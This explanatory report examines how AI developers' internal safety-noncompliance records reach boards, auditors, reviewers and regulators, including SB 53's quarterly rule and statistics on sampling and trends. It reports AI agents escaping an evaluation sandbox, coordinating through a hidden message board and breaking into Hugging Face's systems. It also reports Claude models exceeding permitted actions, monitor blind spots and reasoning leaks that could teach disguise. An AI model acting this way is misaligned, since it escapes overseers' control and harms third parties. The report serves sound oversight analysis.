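# Who sees AI developers' internal records of safety noncompliance: boards, auditors and regulators

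## Noncompliance records and who might receive them

A noncompliance record is an entry in an AI developer's internal files about a suspected or confirmed departure from the company's own safety rules. For example, an employee might report that a team skipped a test, or a manager might note that an evaluation finished late. The public seldom sees these records, although it can usually read the rules.

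Those rules make up a safety framework, which a developer publishes to explain how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework. These documents typically set out capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection), the tests for detecting them, the protections each threshold calls for, and who decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

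A deviation is any departure from what the safety framework, or a procedure under it, requires. Deviations are easier to spot when a company has written its rules precisely, but most companies wrote them loosely. For example, it is hard to show that a developer has deviated from a promise to act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. They also found that vague wording often makes it hard to determine whether a company has kept a commitment.

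Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but the law now relies on them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to showing compliance with the AI Act, must give their frameworks to the EU AI Office. On its transparency pages, Anthropic describes the RSP as its voluntary policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework as the one that serves SB 53. An Anthropic team could therefore deviate from the RSP without breaking state law.

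### How a deviation enters the files

The most familiar noncompliance record is the staff report. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), employees may report potential noncompliance anonymously or under their own names. The report can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who carries out the policy, or to at least one other executive who does not answer to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Early in 2026, Anthropic also gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

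Other entries come from monitoring, when someone compares what the company does with what it has written down. Anthropic, for example, publishes Risk Reports assessing its models' risks every three to six months. It has promised to keep to the descriptions of protections in these reports or to track and report noteworthy deviations from them. Anthropic also plans to centralise logs of all critical AI-development work and have AI systems search them for problems, such as concerning behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. These automated searches could produce far more entries than employees submit.

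An approved exception differs from a hidden or overlooked violation because someone with authority has let a team depart from a rule, ideally in writing and beforehand. Exceptions can be hard to distinguish from interpretations of a rule. Anthropic's RSO makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and if the RSO reads a rule generously, there may be no exception to record.

Finally, an investigation file contains what the company learned when it followed up a suspicion, the evidence, and any remedy. Anthropic promises to investigate every staff report promptly, correct the problem if it substantiates the report, and document both the report and the findings. Mistaken complaints should therefore have files too.

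### Anthropic's self-review of October 2024

Outsiders have had an occasional glimpse of this material. In October 2024, a year after it adopted the RSP, Anthropic reviewed its own adherence and published four shortfalls:

- Its most recent evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, the methods that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. The missing ones included asking the model to reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. Without them a test can understate what a model is able to do.
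- Evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the "6x scaling buffer", a margin intended to keep a model that had tested clear of a danger threshold below it even if the company scaled up training sixfold.
- Staff had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which may well be right. Three days is a short delay, and the company's explanation that the extra time produced better tests is plausible. But readers could not check that rating, because the Capability Report that disclosed the missing techniques was an internal document. In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the policy as part of its response. It lengthened the testing interval to six months, resolved the ambiguity about autonomy tasks and revised the text to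 account for the difficulty with the buffer. Readers would have needed the underlying records to tell whether the old rules were unworkable or merely inconvenient.

All this predates Anthropic's comprehensive rewrite of the RSP, published in February 2026; version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The rewrite changed what the company can deviate from. Many of its safety goals are now public targets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic grades itself against but does not treat as hard commitments. Each Risk Report must also cover noteworthy cases in which the company's protections departed from those in the previous report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency of both documents but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

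### Raw logs, summaries and trends

A reader can see the same deviation in a raw log, a summary or a trend. A raw log contains the original entries and their evidence, before anyone has selected or graded them. For the late evaluations of 2024, it might include the due date, the completion date and staff messages about the delay. A summary is an account of selected cases written by someone inside the company, such as Anthropic's published list of four shortfalls. A trend gives only counts or rates of deviations over time, such as the share of evaluations that finished late each quarter.

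### The possible recipients

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 for not having been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman returned and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The episode shows how quickly a board's use of its strongest power can be reversed, though not how directors respond to a safety record, since an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. Anthropic has committed to giving its board quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, and SB 53 also has a quarterly rule.

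Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock-market listing, the trust generally elects, and can remove, a majority of the board's directors. Trustees who saw a troubling record could replace directors or ask for an outside review of a Risk Report.

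Internal auditors are employees who check other employees' work. In established industries, they usually report to the board as well as to senior management. They can compare records with what happened and press for corrections, but they cannot dismiss or fine anyone. Seven of the twelve AI companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for internal audit, though the assessment covered written commitments and not daily practice. Giving auditors access to records would matter as much as having auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes what they should see and warns that audits of governance become superficial if a company withholds documents such as board minutes.

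An outside reviewer belongs to a separate organisation and can publish an opinion. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The consultancy Accenture is also to supply embedded evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should have access to or how they should report. These arrangements are voluntary, and publicity is the main sanction available to a reviewer who finds a deviation.

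State agencies can do more because they have legal authority. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which the law defines as four kinds of event, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue for fines. Many deviations, such as a late evaluation by itself, fall outside this reporting duty even where they might violate a company's published framework.

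The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models sold in Europe. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the office. The Commission can also demand documents and impose fines.

A legislature can compel testimony and documents, and it can change what every other recipient has a right to see. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full title refers to independent evaluation and reporting, on 23 July 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), favours legislation in the same area and lists testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, among five principles for a law.

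### Why the choice of recipient is hard

The people who write noncompliance records answer to the management whose conduct the records describe. At Anthropic, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves decisions to develop and deploy models, oversees and interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy, and receives reports of violations. Even a scrupulous officer in that position has a reason to read an ambiguous rule generously, and subordinates have a reason not to challenge that reading. The alternative channels for staff reports reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because they help only when an employee decides to use them.

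Anthropic is not unusually bad in this respect. Stelling and colleagues found no executive risk officer in eight of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic's framework has an RSO, though they could not tell from it whether the RSO's job is to make decisions or to challenge them. Anthropic's arrangements attract scrutiny partly because the company has written more of them down than other developers have.

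Sending the records to outsiders creates other risks. Some entries will describe weaknesses in safeguards that an attacker could exploit, or details of training that a competitor would value. Anthropic gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for showing evaluators material that it keeps from the public. Raw logs can also expose employees, because the details of an anonymous complaint can identify the person who made it.

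A record that says "we did not follow the framework" helps a safety team fix a problem, but it may also help an attorney general prove a violation. Shareholders can also sue over what a company knew and failed to disclose, and Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026. A prudent lawyer might therefore advise staff to write less. Other industries have evidence on whether people record less when more readers have access.

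Outsiders can also misread the records they receive. A newspaper could have accurately reported the three-day delay in 2024 as a breach of Anthropic's safety policy, but readers would have needed some knowledge of model evaluations to see why a late test might be better than a rushed one. A regulator without technical staff could make the opposite mistake and dismiss the missing elicitation techniques as a formality, even though they directly affect whether a test result is meaningful.

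Access is therefore a separate decision for each recipient and each form. A body that can dismiss executives may need enough detail to know whom to hold responsible, while a legislature weighing a new reporting rule may learn more from rates across the industry than from any one file. The main questions are these:

| Recipient | Raw log | Summary | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | When should directors read the original entries themselves? | Who writes the quarterly account, and who checks it? | What rise in deviations should lead directors to intervene? |
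| LTBT | Can trustees obtain entries if management objects? | How much do their briefings cover deviations? | Can trustees use rates to judge the directors they elect? |
| Internal auditors | Do they have unrestricted access? | Can they test it against the entries? | Do they calculate the rates themselves? |
| Outside reviewers | Does employee-like access extend to investigation files? | May they publish their own account? | Can they compare one company with another? |
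| State agencies | Can they demand entries without a reported incident? | Which deviations must a developer report? | Would regular counts reveal problems before an incident? |
| EU AI Office | Can it obtain the entries behind a company's account? | What must providers send without a request? | Can it compare rates across providers? |
| Legislature | When would a demand for original entries be justified? | Is a company's own account a sound basis for a law? | Should a law require companies to publish rates? |

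## What raw logs, summaries and trends reveal and hide

Before a deviation appears in a regular report to readers outside the responsible team, staff usually notice it, record it, grade its severity, escalate it to someone with more authority, summarise it and add it to a count. Each step can lose information, and people further along often can't tell that this has happened. Even a raw log contains only what staff noticed and recorded, and summaries and trends also depend on choices made in the later steps.

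### From event to report

In an invented example, a developer's rules require a safety test after every major change to a model. An engineer makes such a change and releases the new version to colleagues without running the test.

Nobody can report noncompliance until someone notices it. If a company checks only the changes that engineers have labelled "major", an unlabelled one will go unchecked. Actual monitoring is also incomplete. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews Anthropic's description of how it monitors its own staff's use of its models. One automated monitor covers a 25% sample of the exchanges in which a model might take an impactful action through the most common coding tools, and some employees' use is not monitored at all. Filters can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic discovered in 2026 that, for several generations of models, it had misconfigured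 the filters meant to keep a set of unwanted transcripts out of its training data.

Suppose a colleague notices that an engineer missed a required test and mentions it in a chat. The engineer runs the test late, the model passes, and neither of them files anything, so the company has no noncompliance record of the deviation. Even if they do file one, an entry that reads "test completed late" leaves out the chat messages, which might show whether the engineer forgot the rule or decided to ignore it.

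A manager who grades the entry will probably look at the outcome. The model passed, so the lapse seems minor, although it would have exposed colleagues to a dangerous model if the model had failed. Software now does part of this grading. At Anthropic, a second stage of monitoring removes likely false alarms before researchers read around 50 cases a week by hand. According to thezvi, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removes most of the real ones. That may be a sensible trade, since nobody could read everything, but researchers who read only the remaining cases can't tell what is missing.

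Entries that managers grade as minor normally stay with the team. If four teams each miss a test in the same month, each manager sees only one small lapse, and no executive learns that there were four.

A quarterly summary for the board could accurately say that one safety test finished late and the model passed. That summary would leave out that nothing in the release system had stopped the engineer, which a director might consider more important. Staff must also decide whether to count the episode as one deviation or two (a missing test and an unlabelled change), and whether to record it in the quarter when it happened or the quarter when someone found it. If a new manager makes these decisions differently, the trend will change even though nobody's conduct has.

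### A gap that left no log: Anthropic's contractor platforms

Anthropic uses contractors from outside vendors to talk to its models and rate their answers. It also runs blocking classifiers, automated filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic admitted in its *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) that for eleven months it had not applied those filters to the contractors.

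The gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, and lasted until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. The company now thinks someone planning an attack could probably have found work at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer, someone who deliberately tries to get dangerous answers from a model.

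The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and, with it, the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The conversations survived as transcripts, but no record identified which ones had been flagged.

A director or regulator with unlimited access to Anthropic's noncompliance records would therefore have learned nothing about this gap while it was open. Someone could have found it by sending a harmless trial message through every platform and checking that the filter caught it and that an entry appeared. Trend data might also have revealed the gap if Anthropic had counted flags by platform. Filters on a busy platform normally produce some flags, if only false alarms, so a count of zero would have looked suspicious, but a company-wide total would have hidden it.

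After finding the gap, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

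The result is fairly reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic itself described a red-teaming job as a likely way in for an attacker. If ten of the 378 transcripts had been real attempts under cover of that job, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a 57% chance of including any of them. The reader would then have had to tell a real attempt from a simulated one, which is hard because good red-teaming is meant to look real. The whole review also depends on whether Sonnet 5 flagged the right transcripts.

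The gap also made an earlier summary wrong. When Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, the filters were still off and its staff had not considered the contractor platforms a source of risk. They rated the risk "very low", and in August the company corrected that rating to "low". Readers could not have caught the mistake from the report, because Anthropic's staff did not know about it either. Anthropic now sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

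It had another reason to think so. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and were using them for unassigned work. The access remained open for several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, again without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, but had not noticed it on its own.

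### A warning that did not reach the leaders: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the contractor case, nobody had the information. At OpenAI, several people had parts of it.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this to California depends on the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Whether or not the events broke a rule in OpenAI's safety framework, the early warnings travelled the same path that a noncompliance record would. The technical report that OpenAI later published gives enough dates to reconstruct who knew what:

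| Date (2026) | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, through which agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to |
| 27 June | Incident responders and on-call staff | Investigated an alert, traced it to a hacking evaluation and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
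| 5 July | Incident responders | Investigated a second alert, found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server, and took it offline |
| 5–6 July | Leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents | Did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed hacking evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI yet | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
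| 16–17 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face announced an intrusion; OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Incident responders | Investigated another alert, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Found evidence of the link, told Hugging Face and began containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Disclosed the incident publicly |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the day OpenAI made the connection. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it on 5–6 July, although they were already dealing with a compromised server. Hacking evaluations resumed two days after the compromise was discovered. On 17 July, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face about the intrusion because OpenAI was a possible victim.

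The on-call staff had a reasonable excuse, because the evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. Suspicious activity during a run may have looked like a normal part of the test. The other observations also had innocent explanations individually, but together they showed agents sharing what they had learned and repeatedly getting past the limits on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is still reviewing how it handles such incidents and plans to centralise its incident response.

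It is less clear that escalation would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI added restrictions on 5 and 6 July, and the agents then used a different, previously unknown weakness. But leaders who understood the message board might have kept the evaluations switched off for longer, which would at least have given the company more time.

If OpenAI's board had asked for a summary on 6 July, the summary would probably have described a compromised server and a prompt repair, because the leaders most likely to approve it did not know about the rest. The raw material from May and June contained more, but a director would have needed to connect observations that specialists had not. For this kind of failure, a reader's technical knowledge and access to several teams' files matter more than seniority.

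### What summaries leave out

Summaries sometimes omit details for good reasons. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it acknowledges giving less detail about each case for that reason. It rates the real-world impact as minimal, but readers have to take that rating on trust, as with the company's 2024 self-review.

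Outsiders can rarely compare a summary with the fuller record behind it. The August Risk Report offers one such comparison, of an odd kind. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, left out or over-redacted anything that the company knew. According to The Next Web, the exercise took 24 minutes. The resulting review was favourable overall, calling the section candid and largely faithful, but it also contained three criticisms:

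- One part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the section relied, had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that ranked among the most informative about its models' alignment, although it could have published an abstracted version.

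The review also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. A reader of the finished report sees only the rating "low" and can't tell how close the decision was. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report anyway.

A Claude model is a compromised reviewer of a report about Claude models, as the opening lines of its review state. But its criticisms are probably sound, because they went against the company's interest and the company accepted them. They also show that an honest summary can be more comforting than its sources, which someone who receives only the summary would struggle to discover. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal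 version of the report, so they could test the report's reasoning but not check it against the underlying records.

### How many raw records a reader needs to check

A director or regulator who gets the raw log may not have time to read all of it. How much would a sample reveal?

Suppose a company made 200 noncompliance records last year and wrongly graded four of them as minor. If its summary covers only the records it graded as serious, readers of the summary won't see those four.

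Now suppose that a reader picks 20 of the 200 records at random. They will miss all four mistakes only if every one of the 20 comes from the other 196. There are C(200,20) ways to choose 20 records out of 200, and C(196,20) of them avoid the four, so the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − C(196,20)/C(200,20) ≈ 35%

With 60 records the chance rises to about 76%. To reach 95%, the reader would need to check 105 records, more than half the log.

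Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the reader recognises a wrong grade on sight. If the reader recognised each wrong grade only half the time, the chance of catching one in a sample of 20 would fall from 35% to about 19%.

Knowing where to look helps far more than reading more records. If 40 of the 200 records concern biological safeguards and all four mistakes are among them, a reader who suspects this and draws 20 of those 40 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, compared with 35% when drawing 20 from all 200. This is an argument for giving raw logs to people who understand the systems and letting them choose what to open. Random selection is still useful because a company cannot predict or steer it. If the company selects the 20 records, these probabilities no longer apply, because it could leave out all four mistakes, deliberately or otherwise.

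Finding one wrong grade also gives the reader a reason to ask for the rest of the log. None of this would have helped with Anthropic's contractor platforms, where there were no entries to sample.

### When a rising count means something

Trends are quick to read and reveal little about any individual employee, so they are easier to share than raw logs or summaries. They are also easy to misread, especially when the numbers are small.

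Suppose a company records an average of four deviations a quarter, and this quarter it records eight. If deviations happen independently and at a steady average rate, the quarterly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k deviations is e^(−4) × 4^k / k!. Adding this up for eight and above gives about 5%. So a company in which nothing had changed would still record eight or more deviations in about one quarter out of twenty, and would have at least one such quarter in roughly one year out of five.

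A board that investigated whenever the quarterly count of deviations reached eight would sometimes be reacting to chance. If deviations were independent and averaged four a quarter, the count would still reach eight in about 5% of quarters. The board would also miss real increases, because if the average doubled to eight, the count would reach eight in only about 55% of quarters. With so few events, no other threshold does much better. In practice, false alarms would occur in more than 5% of quarters because deviations are seldom independent. One misconfigured system can cause several in a week.

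A count of logged deviations is hard to interpret because it depends on both how many happen and what share of them staff record. If eight deviations happen in a quarter and staff record half of them, the count is four. If the company then makes reporting easier and staff record all eight, the count doubles although conduct hasn't changed. If deviations instead double to 16 while staff become warier of reporting and record only a quarter of them, the count stays at four.

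No statistical method can separate the rate of lapses (λ) from the share that gets logged (p) using the counts alone. The company needs other evidence about p. For example, an auditor could use test dates or server data to find a set of lapses independently of the log, then check how many of them were in it.

An overall trend can also hide a change in severity. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its models' written reasoning from one of the training runs that had produced the main model involved. The overall rate of unauthorised communication by agents stayed fairly constant during training, but the rate of more significant cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

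Even a simple total can leave readers unsure what it counts. In the summer of 2026, the figure 141,006 circulated in connection with Anthropic's security evaluations, along with a count of three incidents. thezvi took 141,006 for the number of times a model had unintended access to the internet. The office of US congressman Greg Casar took it for the number of runs Anthropic had reviewed, and wrote to ask the company what period, models and types of evaluation it covered and whether the three incidents were the only ones. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that a much larger search had identified four evaluations in which models reached the open internet. The three and the four can't be compared directly, because the first is a count of incidents and the second is a count of evaluations from a search of far more material.

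Later discoveries can also change old figures. Anthropic has tried to keep its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, away from the systems that score models in training, because a model whose reasoning is scored may learn to disguise it. It now estimates that this separation failed in 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rates show no clear trend, and they are provisional because Anthropic has more than once believed it had removed almost all the leaks and then found more. A table of past rates should therefore show when it was last revised.

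### Evidence from whistleblowing hotlines

Companies in other industries have asked the same question about their whistleblowing hotlines, the phone lines and websites employees use to report misconduct internally. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* explains that many reports may point to widespread misconduct, but few reports may mean that employees think reporting is futile.

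The largest study of the question, Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, a firm that sells reporting systems. The study compared how actively each company's employees used the system with how the company fared. Its measures of activity included the number of reports, how many employees took part and how much information they gave.

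Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* notes that companies with more whistleblower reports had fewer and smaller government fines and less exposure to lawsuits. They were also typically more profitable, and their return on assets grew more over the period. Stubben and Welch (2018), who did the research, conclude in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* that more reports do not necessarily mean a company has more problems. They take a greater number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early.

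The study cannot show that reports cause the better outcomes, because nobody randomly assigned companies busy or quiet hotlines. Competent managers might both encourage reports and keep the company out of court. This is plausible because companies in the study used their reporting systems less if they were growing rapidly, showed signs of manipulating their earnings, or had weaker governance and internal controls. Any of those traits could itself lead to lawsuits. Researchers can adjust for the differences they can measure, but not for the overall quality of a company's managers.

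The study also covers only customers of one vendor, so it leaves out companies that had no hotline or ran their own. The reports concerned matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, and employees may feel differently about reporting a colleague's missed safety test. The main finding comes from comparing companies, whereas a board usually watches one company over time. The finding supports the view that a high number of reports is not in itself a bad sign, but it doesn't show that a rise at a particular AI developer is good news.

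Readers have reason to be suspicious of low counts from AI developers, which are growing very quickly. NAVEX Global (2018), in an article about the research, describes executives whose stated "goal" was no reports at all, and points out that this is easy to achieve if employees don't know about the hotline or don't feel comfortable using it. NAVEX sells hotlines and gains if companies believe this, but the logic still holds. According to Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right*, Welch thinks boards should demand data on internal reporting, and would ideally like the reports to be public.

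A count of reports shows only that people used the reporting system. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on what happens when a company punishes misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which the paper treats as the usual case. According to the paper, a whistleblowing system can make a company where misconduct is common falsely appear compliant. This suggests that anyone who receives an AI developer's count of deviations should also ask how many the developer investigated, how many it confirmed and how long it took to fix them.

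## Boards of directors and California's quarterly rule

A board can act only on the information it receives, and management usually decides what to send. Since January 2026, section 1107.1(e) of California's Labor Code, which SB 53 added, has required the largest AI developers to run an anonymous channel for safety complaints and to share the complaints with their directors every quarter. Anthropic also has its own rule about what its board must hear. Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who made no effort to learn about serious dangers.

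### Who can use the channel

The clause, which FindLaw reproduces in full, opens the anonymous channel to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how broadly this definition applies. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, points out that some thefts of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) count as critical safety incidents. A broad reading would therefore cover every information security engineer, while a narrow one would cover only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risks.

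Under the Act, a covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

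A covered employee may also report that the company has violated SB 53 itself. This is more useful for ordinary deviations because, according to LawAI, a large developer violates the law when it fails to comply with its own published framework. An employee who learns that a team skipped a test the framework requires can therefore report it without estimating how many deaths the model might have caused.

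The company must then update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, Anthropic takes anonymous reports through a tool from the hotline vendor NAVEX. Such platforms typically give the reporter a password for logging back in, so the reporter and the company can exchange messages without the company learning the reporter's name. The reporter can also tell from the monthly updates when nothing is happening, and that may be the time to go to the state's attorney general instead.

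The company must share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors at least once each quarter. It does not have to share them with an officer or director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing. This exception does not forbid sharing, so a company could show the accusation to the accused executive without breaking this clause, although doing so might help the employee in a later retaliation suit. The other officers and directors still receive the report. The exception also covers only the quarterly sharing, so the accused executive could run the channel, unless a court decided that such a process was not "reasonable". LawAI warns that such an arrangement could deter people from reporting.

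### Whether directors must see the reports themselves

Under the quarterly duty, the company must share "the disclosures and responses of the process", but SB 53 doesn't define "disclosures" or "responses". Some law firms have described this as a duty to provide summaries, and LawAI calls it a duty to provide "updates", though neither word appears in this part of the clause.

The act uses different words for what recipients other than directors get. The employee who made the report gets an "update" under the same subdivision, and the state's Office of Emergency Services gets a "summary" of a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Courts generally presume that a legislature that chose different words in one act meant different things. On that presumption, directors should get what the employee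 wrote and what the company replied.

The wording of the exception supports this reading. The exception applies when a covered employee has alleged wrongdoing "in a disclosure or response". Employees can make allegations only in what they write or say, so a "response" seems to include an employee's follow-up message. Both words would then refer to the communications themselves, not to a manager's description of them.

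The words "shared with" do not prescribe a format, so there is a reasonable case for summaries. A verbatim complaint can also reveal its author through its phrasing or a detail that only a few people knew. That risk is a reason for a company to redact identifying details, such as a project name, and pass on the rest of the complaint rather than summarize it.

The difference matters most when the company rejects a complaint. Suppose an employee writes that a team gave colleagues a new model before running a required safety test, and the company replies that the framework does not require the test for internal releases. A director who reads both messages can check the reply against the framework. If the quarterly paper says only "one report received, not substantiated", the director does not have the details needed to do so.

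Even on the stricter reading, directors get less than a raw log. The investigator's interviews, server data and draft conclusions do not count as disclosures unless the employee attached them, and they may not count as responses either. A board could therefore receive the complaint and the outcome without the evidence that connects them, and a director who wanted that evidence would have to ask for it.

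### Deviations that never enter the channel

The duty begins only when a covered employee submits a disclosure. This clause does not require management to tell the board about anything the company learns in another way.

Automated monitoring is one such source. If software finds that a team has used a model without the required filters, and engineers fix the problem, nobody has disclosed anything through the channel. Anthropic's eleven-month failure to apply its biological-weapons filters to contractors would have fallen outside the rule unless a covered employee had reported it through the channel after the discovery. The board may therefore not learn of a serious problem that the company's own monitoring detects.

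Approved exceptions are also likely to go unreported, because an employee who knows that an executive signed off on a late evaluation may see no reason to raise it. Yet directors might care a great deal about twelve approved exceptions in a quarter, particularly if the same executive approved them all.

Employees also raise most concerns in conversation. SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause for a concern and takes it to a manager or to a colleague with authority to investigate it. But the quarterly duty covers only the disclosures and responses "of the process", so the directors need not be told about a conversation with a manager. OpenAI's on-call staff learned about the agents' message board in June 2026 through ordinary incident response, and this clause would not have required anyone to tell OpenAI's directors.

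The channel also excludes contractors, because the Labor Code protects only employees. LawAI considers this a serious gap, since AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few people would want to rely on that before reporting. Anthropic's policy may cover more people. AIWI reads it as covering research partners and evaluation organisations, although Anthropic wrote it specifically for employees and board members.

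Anthropic's RSP is separate from its SB 53 framework, which creates a further gap. If an employee reports a breach of the RSP alone, the quarterly rule applies only if the employee also believes the breach points to a catastrophic danger.

An earlier version of the bill, preserved by CalMatters, would have opened the anonymous channel to any employee but covered fewer kinds of misconduct than the final bill. A still earlier version would have required large developers, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to report on any substantial noncompliance with their safety protocols. That audit could have found deviations that no employee reported, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

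Even a report made through the channel can reach directors late. If "each quarter" means each calendar quarter, a company could share its reports on 1 January, receive a new one on 2 January and lawfully hold it until 30 June. If an OpenAI employee had reported the message board through the channel on 27 June, after the company had completed its sharing for the second quarter, the directors might not have seen the report until 30 September, more than two months after the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

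### Good faith, reasonable cause and the $10,000 fine

An employee needs only a good-faith belief, meaning an honest one, to use the anonymous channel. To sue for retaliation under section 1107.1, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a danger or a violation, which means the facts available to the employee must support the belief.

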